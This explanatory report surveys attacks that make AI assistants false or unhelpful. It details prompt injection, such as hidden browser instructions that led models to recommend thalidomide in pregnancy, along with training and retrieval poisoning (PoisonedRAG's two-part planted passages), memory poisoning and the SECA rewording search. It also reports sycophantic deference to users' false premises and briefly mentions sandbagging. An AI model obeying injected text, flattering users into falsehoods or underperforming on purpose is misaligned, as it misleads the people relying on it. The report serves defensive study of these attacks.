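# Adversarial attacks that make AI assistants wrong or unhelpful

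## What is an attack on truthfulness or usefulness?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave. Most published attacks try to extract content that the developer meant the assistant to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A smaller body of research covers attacks on the service itself. In these attacks, a user asks an ordinary question and, because of what someone else did beforehand, gets a falsehood, a slanted recommendation, an answer to a different question, a refusal or a very long wait.

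The victim often doesn't notice the attack, because a fluent false answer looks just like a true one. The attacker can also choose where to interfere, and the options depend on how the assistant works.

### How an assistant builds an answer

An AI assistant is built on a large language model. Xu and Parhi (2025) explain in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* that the model produces text by estimating which word most probably comes next, adding it to the text so far and repeating. It learns to do this from a huge body of text from the internet, books, research papers and computer code. Developers then train it further on people's examples and ratings to make its answers helpful. Anyone who can slip text into the training material can influence those answers before a user asks anything.

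The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's question and usually much more, including a system prompt in which the developer defines the assistant's role and rules.

Training ends on some date and leaves out private files, so many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers from them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into stages. The system first cuts its documents into short passages and represents each one's meaning numerically. When a question comes in, the system finds the passages that match it best, ranks them and adds the top-ranked ones to the prompt with the question. The model then writes its answer.

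Memory is a newer addition. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants now keep notes between conversations about a user's preferences and past projects, along with standing instructions such as a request to cite sources in every summary. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that works through a problem before the final answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so a bad step in the trace can carry through to the conclusion. A longer trace also takes more time and costs more money.

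When the model writes its answer, all of this except the training is in one long text, with no separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses to this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A web page that the assistant was only supposed to summarize can contain a command, and the model may obey it. The researchers compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's text as if it were code. When a third party places instructions in text a language model reads and the model follows them, the technique is called prompt injection. NIST calls it indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from cases where the user is the attacker.

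### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Computer security experts have long sorted attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and outputs stay correct, and availability means that legitimate users can use the service when they need it.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied two of the three, integrity and availability, to machine learning. Its running example was an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or hostile. An integrity attack gets a hostile event labeled "normal". An availability attack makes the detector mislabel so many normal and hostile events that it becomes useless, and its administrators may have to switch it off.

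*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) made the scheme more precise. In its version, availability attacks work mainly through false alarms. For example, an attacker might add everyday words to spam until the filter starts blocking normal mail. In an integrity attack, a spammer might send harmless messages that reuse the vocabulary of a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to let the advertisement through. The scheme also distinguished attacks that tamper with training from those that only exploit the finished system, and attacks that target one message from those that target a broad class of messages.

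A filter issues one of two labels, so each violation corresponds to a recognizable kind of mistake. The old definitions don't fit an assistant, which writes free text. Vassilev and colleagues redefine an integrity attack as one that forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. In practice, the output is wrong or biased while the system appears to work normally. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system by making it refuse, stall or become too costly to use. Confidentiality falls under privacy and covers the theft of training data, private documents or details of the model. Their March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026.

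For generative systems, the taxonomy has a fourth category, misuse enablement, which includes jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who gets the content they wanted, and any harm falls on other people. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in indirect prompt injection, the user is often the one harmed. But the two kinds of attack can use the same methods. A planted web page can use jailbreak techniques to override the system prompt and make the model summarize a source falsely, so the wording of an attack does not determine its category.

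### Attackers, channels and goals

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. Four kinds of attacker cover most of the literature on assistants.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The wording of the prompt | A tester rephrases a question until the model gets it wrong |
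| Intermediary | Text passing between user and model | A browser add-on inserts hidden instructions |
| Web author | Pages, files and links the assistant may open | A company publishes a page written to be fetched and repeated |
| Data supplier | Training text, or a finished model that others build on | Someone seeds the web with false medical claims before a developer collects it |

The user seems an odd attacker to include in this list, since few people want a wrong answer to their own question. This attacker usually represents an ordinary user who gets a wrong answer by bad luck. For example, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *SECA*, which searches for natural rewordings of a question that keep its meaning but draw a wrong answer, and a real user could type one of these by accident. The intermediary, who alters another person's query in transit, doesn't fit neatly into any of the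 four attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list (sending queries, controlling outside resources, controlling training data and controlling the model).

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, such as a particular drug or brand, while an untargeted attack accepts any error. Both damage integrity, whereas attacks that cause refusals or extra cost damage availability. An off-topic answer falls somewhere between the two, because the assistant seems to be working but the user gets nothing useful. Under the NIST definitions, it can count as either, because a planted instruction that makes an assistant do some other task is an attack on integrity, and one that leaves it unable to produce helpful output is an attack on availability.

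Xu and colleagues also distinguish attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks on whatever people may later ask about a topic. The second kind is closer to the position of a company or a propagandist, who cannot know how each user will phrase a question. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 had this kind of open-ended target, including attempts to extract unknown private records. Most of the papers (42 of 64) study attacks that plant material in the knowledge source before any retrieval happens.

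### One question, five attacks

A woman in early pregnancy might ask an assistant what she can safely take for nausea. Without interference, the assistant lists some standard options and suggests checking with a doctor or pharmacist. An attacker could use any of the five channels to make that answer wrong or unhelpful.

If the tampering happened in training, the model has learned the false claim and states it in the same assured tone as everything else. It may also give reasons for the claim. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, notes that language models often support false health claims with long, scientific-sounding explanations. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack by replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely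 to repeat medical errors, but scored about as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the rise in harmful completions was a modest 4.8%.

Attacking through the prompt is quicker. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated malicious browser code that added hidden instructions to a pregnant patient's first message, to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects. In a real attack of this kind, the patient would see only her own words and the reply. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None of the models recommended it in the 15 conversations without the added instructions. Five runs per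 model on a single scenario are too few to establish how often the attack would succeed, and all three models now have successors. The experiment does show that leading models of October 2025 could fail in this way on a question where the right answer is beyond dispute.

Suppose instead that somebody has published a page claiming that a dangerous remedy is safe in pregnancy, and has written it so that search systems rank it highly for her question. This is retrieval poisoning, which means planting or editing documents so that a system fetches them and repeats their claims. Xu and Parhi explain that the page must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and its content must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Unlike prompt injection, plain retrieval poisoning doesn't require the page to contain any instruction. She sees a false answer with a citation, which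 makes it look better supported than an answer without one. For tools that fetch documents or act on a user's behalf, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates instructions hidden in retrieved text as often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

An attack on an assistant's stored memory can affect answers weeks later. A user might click a "Summarize with AI" button on a health website, which opens her assistant with a ready-made prompt to write a summary and remember the site as an authority. When she asks about nausea weeks later, the answer relies on that site, and she has no reason to connect the two events. Microsoft found 50 such prompts in 60 days of email traffic, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health. All were real businesses, and ready-made software for adding the buttons was freely available. The 50 prompts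 were attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviors in its own product, Copilot.

The reasoning trace is the hardest channel to reach directly, so attackers usually reach it through one of the others. A fetched page might contain no false claims about pregnancy, only an instruction to finish some long, pointless task before answering. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks like this, in which a very short instruction causes a great deal of work. The woman may give up before a correct answer arrives. An attacker may instead want the model to reach a wrong conclusion. Xu and Parhi list a group of backdoor attacks that work through reasoning. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In that case, the woman might see a neat series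 of steps with one bad step in the middle.

### Hard cases

An attack can't be defined by a wrong or slanted answer, even though that is the damage in four of these five examples.

If a novelist asks an assistant for bad medical advice to put in a quack doctor's speech, the advice it gives is false, but nobody has attacked the novelist. Liang and colleagues set aside prompts that openly ask for a false response as a trivial kind of attack, because the added request changes what the question means. However, *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models do not reliably resist requests for medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognize the request as flawed. If the person asking plans to pass the result off as fact, the problem is misuse, which belongs with jailbreaks.

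If a browser add-on secretly attaches the novelist's request to a patient's message, the model may receive the same words and return the same advice, but this time the patient is a victim. Lee and colleagues' method is an attack of this type. Because the text can be identical in both cases, no filter can separate them by examining the text alone. A defense needs information about where each part of the prompt came from.

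Errors that a model makes without an adversary are not attacks. They include hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy outside adversarial use from their taxonomy. That seems right as a definition, though a wrong dose is just as harmful to a patient when nobody caused the error deliberately, and a tester who looks for misleading wordings learns something about both attacks and unprovoked errors.

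A recommendation can also be true and still be the product of an attack. If the health site in the memory example publishes accurate articles, everything the woman reads is correct, but she has lost the assistant's impartial choice among sources without agreeing to give it up. Had she saved the site as a favorite herself, the same answer would be good service. The companies involved might reply that they are only doing what businesses have always done to rank well in search engines, and the boundary is blurred. But writing a better article gives the assistant a better reason to cite it, while a hidden instruction to remember the publisher passes off the company's wish as the user's own, which goes well beyond ordinary marketing.

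The last case, which researchers call sandbagging, involves no outside attacker. A model may perform below its ability because of something in its training, for instance by doing worse on tests when a high score would have unwelcome consequences. This serves the user badly, but developers have to address it through how they train and test the model. If a data supplier planted the same behavior and a trigger to activate it, it would be a backdoor and therefore an attack, even though the user might be unable to tell the difference.

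An attack on truthfulness or usefulness is a deliberate act that makes an assistant serve someone else's purpose at the expense of the person relying on it. Barreno and colleagues suggested part of this idea in 2010, when they gave attacker and defender each a table of costs for every possible outcome and remarked that the two would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned. This report's definition is somewhat broader than NIST's, which measures failure against the system's "intended objectives". Those are normally the owner's objectives, so a system whose owner quietly tilts its answers toward a sponsor still meets them, even though it is failing the user.

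### Three basic measures

Clean accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly without an attack, and accuracy under attack is the share of the same questions it answers correctly during one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which each study must define for itself.

The success rate of a targeted attack can't be calculated from accuracy before and after the attack alone. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% but only a third of the new errors are the one the attacker wanted, the targeted attack has succeeded on about 10% of questions. The choice of questions also matters. Liang and colleagues kept only the 347 test questions that all their target models answered correctly without an attack, so accuracy started at 100% and any wrong answer could be attributed to the attack.

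When researchers cannot filter like this, they need a control group. Lee and colleagues ran 108 simulated medical conversations with hidden instructions and 108 without, on three small models that newer ones have since replaced. At the main decision point, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the attacked conversations and 4 of the controls, so the hidden instructions almost certainly caused most of the unsafe recommendations. The effect was less clear later in the conversations about opioids. The bad advice persisted in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but mildly inappropriate advice also appeared in 10 of 36 controls.

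## How can the wording of a prompt make a model state falsehoods?

The prompt is the easiest part of an assistant to interfere with, because an attacker needs no access to training data, documents or stored memory. Rewording a question, or adding one sentence to it, can turn a correct answer into a false one. A model may fail because it never learned the fact, because unusual wording keeps it from using what it learned, or because it goes along with whatever is asserted in the prompt. Counting false answers doesn't distinguish these causes, and some experiments separate them much better than others.

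### Nonsense prompts

Early work used prompts that no person would write. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) picked a false answer in advance, such as "the founder of Apple is Barry Diller", and searched for a prompt that would make a model give it. They attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, two small open models. Anyone can download an open model and inspect its internals, which the search required. At each step, the search calculated which replacements for each token (a word or piece of a word) would most raise the probability of the false answer, tried a random sample of them and kept the best.

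One version of the attack started from a real question and replaced only some of its tokens. It made Vicuna state the chosen falsehood for 92% of questions and Llama 2 for 54%. The other version started from random tokens and produced a string that is meaningless to humans. It succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Llama 2. Longer strings gave the search more tokens to change, and success on Llama 2 rose from 23% with 10 tokens to 65% with 30. These percentages are all rounded multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of 26 questions or a small multiple of that.

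Yao and colleagues concluded that hallucination is a basic property of language models. They supported this with a short proof that attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text, can output any chosen value if an attacker can change the numbers representing each input word without limit. But the proof works by shifting every word until it coincides with the target, and real prompts can contain only existing tokens, so the proof has little bearing on them.

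The version that started from real questions has a similar problem. Yao and colleagues assumed that replacing few tokens would preserve the meaning, but the finished prompts are badly garbled. One question about when a war started became a question about where, and the prompt about Apple's founder now included the word "Barry". These results show that someone with full access can steer a small model, but not how often an ordinary question gets a false answer.

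### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Liang and colleagues designed SECA to find prompts that a real person might type. They rule out gibberish because nobody writes it. They also rule out changed questions and orders to answer falsely, because a model that does what these prompts ask has made no mistake. For example, "What is p in 24 = 3p?" looks almost the same as "What is p in 24 = 2p?", but its right answer is 8 instead of 12.

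What remains is an optimization problem. If x₀ is the original question, x a rewording and w a chosen wrong answer, SECA looks for the x that will

maximize log P(w | x), subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ N.

P(w | x) is the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong answer w given the prompt x. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which wording scores highest, but it makes tiny probabilities easier to compare. E equals 1 when the two questions have the same meaning, and N is the set of prompts that read naturally. The tests use multiple-choice questions, so w is a single letter, and SECA picks the wrong option to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

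Two other language models enforce the conditions. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes the rewordings, and Liang and colleagues treat whatever it writes as natural, because such models learned from human text. The checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, sets E to 1 only if each question implies the other and the new one adds nothing, leaves out nothing essential, keeps the original meaning and has the same right answer. The search then runs as follows:

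1. It starts with three copies of the original question.
2. The proposer writes three rewordings of each. The instructions vary at random in verb, style and template, so that the rewordings don't all come out alike.
3. The target model reads each rewording. The search keeps those that make the wrong answer more probable than the best wording found so far.
4. The checker compares each of these with the original question and discards any that changed the meaning.
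5. The three most damaging wordings go into the next round. The search stops after 30 rounds, or sooner if the wrong answer becomes probable enough.

The search uses only the target model's output probabilities, so it also works on commercial models whose providers disclose them. One attack takes about two minutes.

The 347 test questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and covered 16 subjects. For each one, every target model had given the right letter its highest probability. In the attack itself, the models chose their answers partly at random, in line with those probabilities, so they sometimes got even the original wording wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the original questions as a comparison. They counted a success when a model picked a wrong option and then supported it with an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged to be false or unfaithful to the question.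 Averaging their results over the 16 subjects gives these rates:

| Target model | Original wording, at least one success in 30 tries | SECA wording, at least one success in 30 tries | SECA wording, single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 83% | 29% |
| Llama-3-3B | 47% | 81% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11% | 47% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2% | 28% | 13% |
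| GPT-4o-Mini | 1% | 28% | 18% |

The Llama 3 models failed most often on the reworded questions, but they often failed on the original wording too when asked 30 times. The effect of rewording is clearer for GPT-4o-Mini, which almost never failed on the original questions but failed on 18% of the reworded ones at the first attempt. An attack from jailbreak research that adds gibberish to the question did worse than leaving the question unchanged. It succeeded on at most 10% of 218 questions, because the gibberish made the targeted wrong answer letter less likely and the attack's search never made up the loss.

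Successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and use more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra language obscures the question's meaning. That fits their finding that, in subjects such as law and philosophy, questions requiring reasoning were generally easier to attack than questions requiring recall.

The weakest part of the study is the checker that judges whether two questions mean the same. Two people reviewed a sample of its decisions, and of the pairs it had judged the same, one reviewer agreed with only 77% and the other with 68%. The study's near-zero rate of changed meanings comes from this same checker, so it isn't independent evidence. The search also favors rewordings that produce wrong answers, and subtly changing a question's meaning can do that. In one printed example, a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize gradually becomes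 one about a "historical plant". Some of the successes are probably questions whose meaning changed without the checker detecting it, though it's unlikely that all of them are.

### When the answer is in the supplied text

In SECA's tests, the models answered from memory. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave the models a text to answer from and tried to elicit intrinsic hallucinations, which are outputs that contradict the supplied text or have no support in it. The attacker could change only the question. The text stayed fixed, as if a retrieval system had worked perfectly, so the models had the evidence available even when they failed.

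They adapted several attacks, including SECA, to ten models. Five were available only through their providers' interfaces, without output probabilities. For these, a judge model scored each answer on five signs of hallucination, and the search kept the rewording with the highest score. The table shows the share of answers faithful to the text before and after this version of SECA.

| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
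|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% | 84% → 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

The figures in the last column, including the 50-point fall for GPT-5-mini that the study highlights, come from a test set whose passages deliberately contradict common knowledge. A faithful answer there repeats the passage's falsehood, so a fall in faithfulness may not mean more false answers. The figures do show that rewording can make a model abandon its source, which matters a great deal to a company whose assistant must answer from its own documents. The first two columns are better evidence of harm to truthfulness. The GPT-5 models and Gemini lost 10 to 26 points there, less than on the false passages,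 but MiniMax-M2.1 lost 52 points on financial documents, its largest drop.

In the tests on these five models, errors of reasoning were the most common failure, at 29% to 36%, but about 23% of successful attacks instead made the model refuse, hedge or claim that it lacked information. In tests on the open models, several attacks aimed for the reply "Unable to answer", and abstention was the most common failure. Under this report's definitions, these refusals, hedges and abstentions are closer to availability attacks.

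Sharma and colleagues also retested the token-swapping approach from the early work, but required the question to keep its meaning. The attack succeeded in at most 27% of cases on open models, and often in none, so most of its earlier success evidently came from garbling the question. Adding up to three tokens to the end of an unchanged question worked much better, succeeding in up to 82% of cases on one small Llama model. This shows that a model can be sensitive to short additions that carry no information.

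As with SECA, the check on meaning was less reliable than the check on answers. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model more closely about hallucinations than about whether two questions were equivalent. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly smaller models without extended reasoning and leave open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way. Among the models they tested, larger ones were not clearly more resistant.

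### Text added in transit

An attacker who doesn't have to preserve the question's meaning has simpler options. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied attacks by an intermediary, such as a malicious browser extension or a compromised company chatbot. Their framework, Xmera, includes three attacks:

- The instruction attack adds an order to answer incorrectly.
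- The false-context attack puts a relevant false statement before the question. If someone asks which country Angola gained independence from, the added sentence might name Spain instead of Portugal.
- The noise attack adds a statement taken from an unrelated question.

Fastowski and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge collections and tested the attacks only on those a model had answered correctly on its own. The five models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. On average, the instruction attack succeeded 59.6% of the time, the false-context attack 46.5% and the noise attack 25.3%. The highest success rate for any attack was about 85%.

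Larger models were less susceptible to false context, presumably because they had learned the facts better. But the instruction attack worked better on GPT-4o-mini than on any of the smaller models. Fastowski and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o-mini is better at following instructions, while weaker models tend to ignore the added instruction and answer the question. Lee and colleagues' thalidomide experiment, which also hid instructions in the user's message, suggests that newer models still had this weakness in 2025.

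The false-context attack also conflicts with the test on deliberately false passages, because a model fails in Xmera if it follows the supplied text over what it learned in training, and fails Sharma and colleagues' test if it doesn't. A model can do well on both only if it can distinguish a passage its operator wants it to rely on from one a stranger inserted, and the wording of the passage may not show which it is.

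Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attacked questions from three measures of the model's uncertainty. One was entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random attacked question as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The average AUC was 96% for the instruction attack, 87% for false context and 88% for noise. A single classifier for all three attacks did worse, which matters because a real defender would not know which attack to expect.

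The signal is also weakest for false context, where it would be most useful. On one set of questions, the instruction attack raised GPT-4o's average entropy from 0.09 to 0.88, but false context raised it only to 0.12. On another set, false context lowered GPT-4o-mini's entropy from 0.26 to 0.20 because the planted statement gave the model something definite to say. Yao and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2023, refusing any prompt for which the first word of the model's output had high entropy. Their threshold blocked 46% of the nonsense prompts and 62% of the altered questions without blocking any normal ones. Neither group tested an adaptive attack, such as a search for false statements that the model repeats with confidence.

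### False premises

Users can also put false statements into their questions, often by mistake. A patient might repeat a false claim from a forum as fact and then ask a question that depends on it. A good assistant would correct the claim as well as answer the question.

Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026), in *AdversaRiskQA*, wrote 400 prompts to test models in medicine, finance and law. Each prompt is a confident false statement followed by a question. Half the prompts are medical, and their false statements reverse claims that an existing fact-checking collection lists as supported by evidence. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether a reader of the answer would realize the opening statement was false. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample.

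GPT-5 corrected the false statement in 90% of cases on average, and the five open models did so in 69% to 78%. On the harder medical questions, the rate was 87% for GPT-5 and 48% for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. Some of the apparent failures were empty or malformed replies. After Szelestey and colleagues removed the affected questions for all models, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate rose from 73% to 95%, above GPT-5's 91%. The ranking of models on this test can therefore depend on how broken replies are treated.

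The scoring is strict. An answer fails if it leaves the false statement uncorrected, even if everything in the answer is true, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model stated a falsehood. In one finance prompt that all six models failed, the opening statement misdescribes one financial ratio and the question is about another. A model that answers such a question accurately but ignores the opening statement still does the user a disservice by letting a misconception stand.

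Szelestey and colleagues also tested whether a false premise makes the rest of a long answer less accurate. They had one model, Qwen3-30B, answer the questions with and without the false statements. An automated system split each answer into separate claims and checked them by web search. Answers averaged 7.70 correct facts with the false statement and 7.65 without it, and the study found no significant effect on factual accuracy. The effect varied by subject. With the false premise, medical answers averaged 0.80 fewer correct facts, while legal answers averaged 0.97 more, probably because the premise drew longer replies.

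This result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that one false premise doesn't spoil everything else the model writes. But it comes from a single model and a modest number of questions, and a count of correct facts can hide a serious error. An answer with seven accurate facts about a drug and one endorsement of a dangerous myth would score well.

### Missing knowledge or deference?

A model may fail to correct a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact, or it may have the fact and agree with the user anyway. *AdversaRiskQA* can't distinguish these cases, because its main test doesn't check whether each model gives the correct fact when asked neutrally. The distinction matters because more training data or a search tool can supply a missing fact, but neither will help much if the model already has it.

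*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAUNT, a procedure for testing whether a model that goes along with a falsehood does so out of ignorance. The model first writes two true and two false statements about the plot of a well-known film or novel. It then sees the same statements without labels and judges whether each is true. In a friendly conversation, a user then presents the two false scenes as personal favorites. If the model praises a scene that it made up and marked as false, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

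On 1,000 films, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted the false scenes 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%. The rates were 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok 4 and very low for Claude Opus 4. Knowledge doesn't explain these gaps, since Gemini had correctly labeled 94% of its own statements in the earlier step, slightly more than Claude. Most of the false scenes the models accepted were ones they had invented as false and later identified as false. Gemini and DeepSeek often complimented the user on the choice and explained why the imaginary scene was so powerful.

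The procedure has no outside record of the truth. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have labeled a real scene as false, in which case agreeing with the user would correct the error. This surely happens sometimes, but with self-labeling accuracy above 90%, it can't account for failure rates near 60%. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 (Dutta, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) ranks the models in the same order, with Claude strongly resistant, GPT and Grok moderately so, and Gemini and DeepSeek weak. It adds six open models, which did considerably worse. The ranking describes particular models more than whole families, since it compares Anthropic's largest model of the time with one of Google's smaller ones, and all of them now have successors.

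In a simpler experiment from the 2025 study, researchers asked models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, although only about 12% of the films have one. After a follow-up question, GPT-5 had confirmed the scene in 68% of films, more than the older GPT-4o (55%). Claude Opus 4 had confirmed it in 9%, which is below the true share, so it missed some real references. Its resistance may come partly from a general reluctance to confirm things, which would frustrate users who remember a scene correctly.

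Deference can also come from tone. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested this with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They added any combination of four kinds of pressure to each question: demands for obedience, insults to the model's competence, promises of approval for a pleasing answer, and insistence that the user's version of reality be treated as correct. They also varied whether the system prompt prioritized accuracy or pleasing the user. The resulting 32 versions of each question let them estimate the effect of each factor separately. To measure deference, they had the user suggest a specific wrong answer and recorded whether the model endorsed it.

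Prompts that insisted on the user's version of reality had the most consistent effect, reducing accuracy and increasing deference in GPT-5 and all three open Qwen models. For GPT-5, they cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 36, averaged over the other conditions. That would lower 90% accuracy to about 20%. They had no significant effect on either measure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5's result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The text used for this kind of pressure tells the model to answer as if the user's description were correct, which is close to ordering a false answer, so a model that complies may be following an instruction rather than yielding to pressure. An and colleagues also limited replies to 1,024 tokens and counted any reply without a valid option as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy could come from unfinished or evasive replies.

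The insults are a purer test of tone. They had little effect on accuracy in any model and slightly improved it in some, but they made GPT-5 more likely to endorse the user's wrong answer. Demands for obedience improved accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max and reduced it in the other four models. A defense tuned to one model's weaknesses might therefore not protect another.

SECA's results don't fit either explanation well. The target models favored the right answer under the original wording, so they had the knowledge, and the prompts contained no false claims or requests for agreement. Where the meaning did stay the same, the most likely cause is that the models' access to their knowledge depends on phrasing. Xmera's false-context attack is closer to deference, since the models answered correctly until the attack added a sentence contradicting them. But the sentence came with no pressure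 and no sign of who wrote it, and relying on such text is reasonable for a model trained to answer from supplied documents.

The system prompt, which the developer writes, affected every model An and colleagues tested. Telling a model to put the user's satisfaction first lowered the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5 for Qwen3-Max, about 10 for Qwen3-8B and about 50 for GPT-5, though the same caution about GPT-5's unfinished replies applies. A company that writes such an instruction to make its assistant more pleasant may also make it less accurate, even without an attacker.

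## How do poisoned documents change an answer?

An attacker without access to a user's prompt may still be able to tamper with the documents that a system fetches to answer it. For this attack, called retrieval poisoning, to succeed, the search must select a passage containing the false claim, and the model must then use that claim in its answer. The search and the model work quite differently.

### How a planted passage reaches the model

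The retriever, or search component, turns every passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give similar embeddings to texts on similar subjects. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too, scores each passage against it and passes on the k highest-scoring passages. In most of the experiments below, k is five. One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

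Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the attack. Suppose a system fetches two passages for the question "What can I take for nausea in pregnancy?", which has the embedding (0.7, 0.7, 0.1). A hospital leaflet with the embedding (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.89. The table compares the leaflet with three other invented passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
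|---|---|---|
| Hospital leaflet on nausea in pregnancy | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.89 |
| Honest page on travel sickness | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.74 |
| Planted false claim about a remedy | (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.70 |
| The same claim with the question copied in front | (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.94 |

On its own, the false claim scores below both genuine passages, so the model never receives it. With the question copied in front, it ranks first and pushes the travel-sickness page out of the top two. The score measures only resemblance to the question, so nothing at this stage checks whether a passage is true.

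### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack on this weakness. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. They can add passages to the collection but cannot read it or query the model. Each planted passage must meet two conditions:

- The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for the target question.
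- The generation condition is that the model gives the chosen answer when this passage is all it has to read. Zou and colleagues reasoned that such a passage would also be more likely to work alongside others.

The conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would match it perfectly but wouldn't lead the model to any answer, so the attack joins two pieces of text, one for each condition.

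The attacker first creates the part of the document that contains the false claim, using a language model to write about 30 words supporting the chosen answer. The model then tries to answer the question from those words alone. If it gives a different answer, it writes a new version. This took between one and three attempts on average.

The second piece gets the retriever to fetch the passage. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself, since no text resembles a question more closely. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can refine this piece further, and many systems use retrievers that anyone can download. A search program starts with the question and swaps individual words to bring the whole passage's embedding closer to the question's. This takes about 26 seconds per passage.

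Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions from three standard collections. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, MS-MARCO contains real Bing searches, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. They tested the model PaLM 2, which Google has since retired.

| Collection | Honest passages | Correct answers without attack | Attack success, retriever unknown | Attack success, retriever known |
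|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The attacker gained nothing from access to the retriever here. The simpler attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time when users rephrased the question.

Other tests separated the two conditions by planting only the question or only the false claim. On Natural Questions, the system always fetched the copies of the question, but they produced the false answer only 3% of the time. False claims alone succeeded only 69% of the time because the system missed about half of them. On HotpotQA, false claims alone succeeded every time because they already closely resembled the questions.

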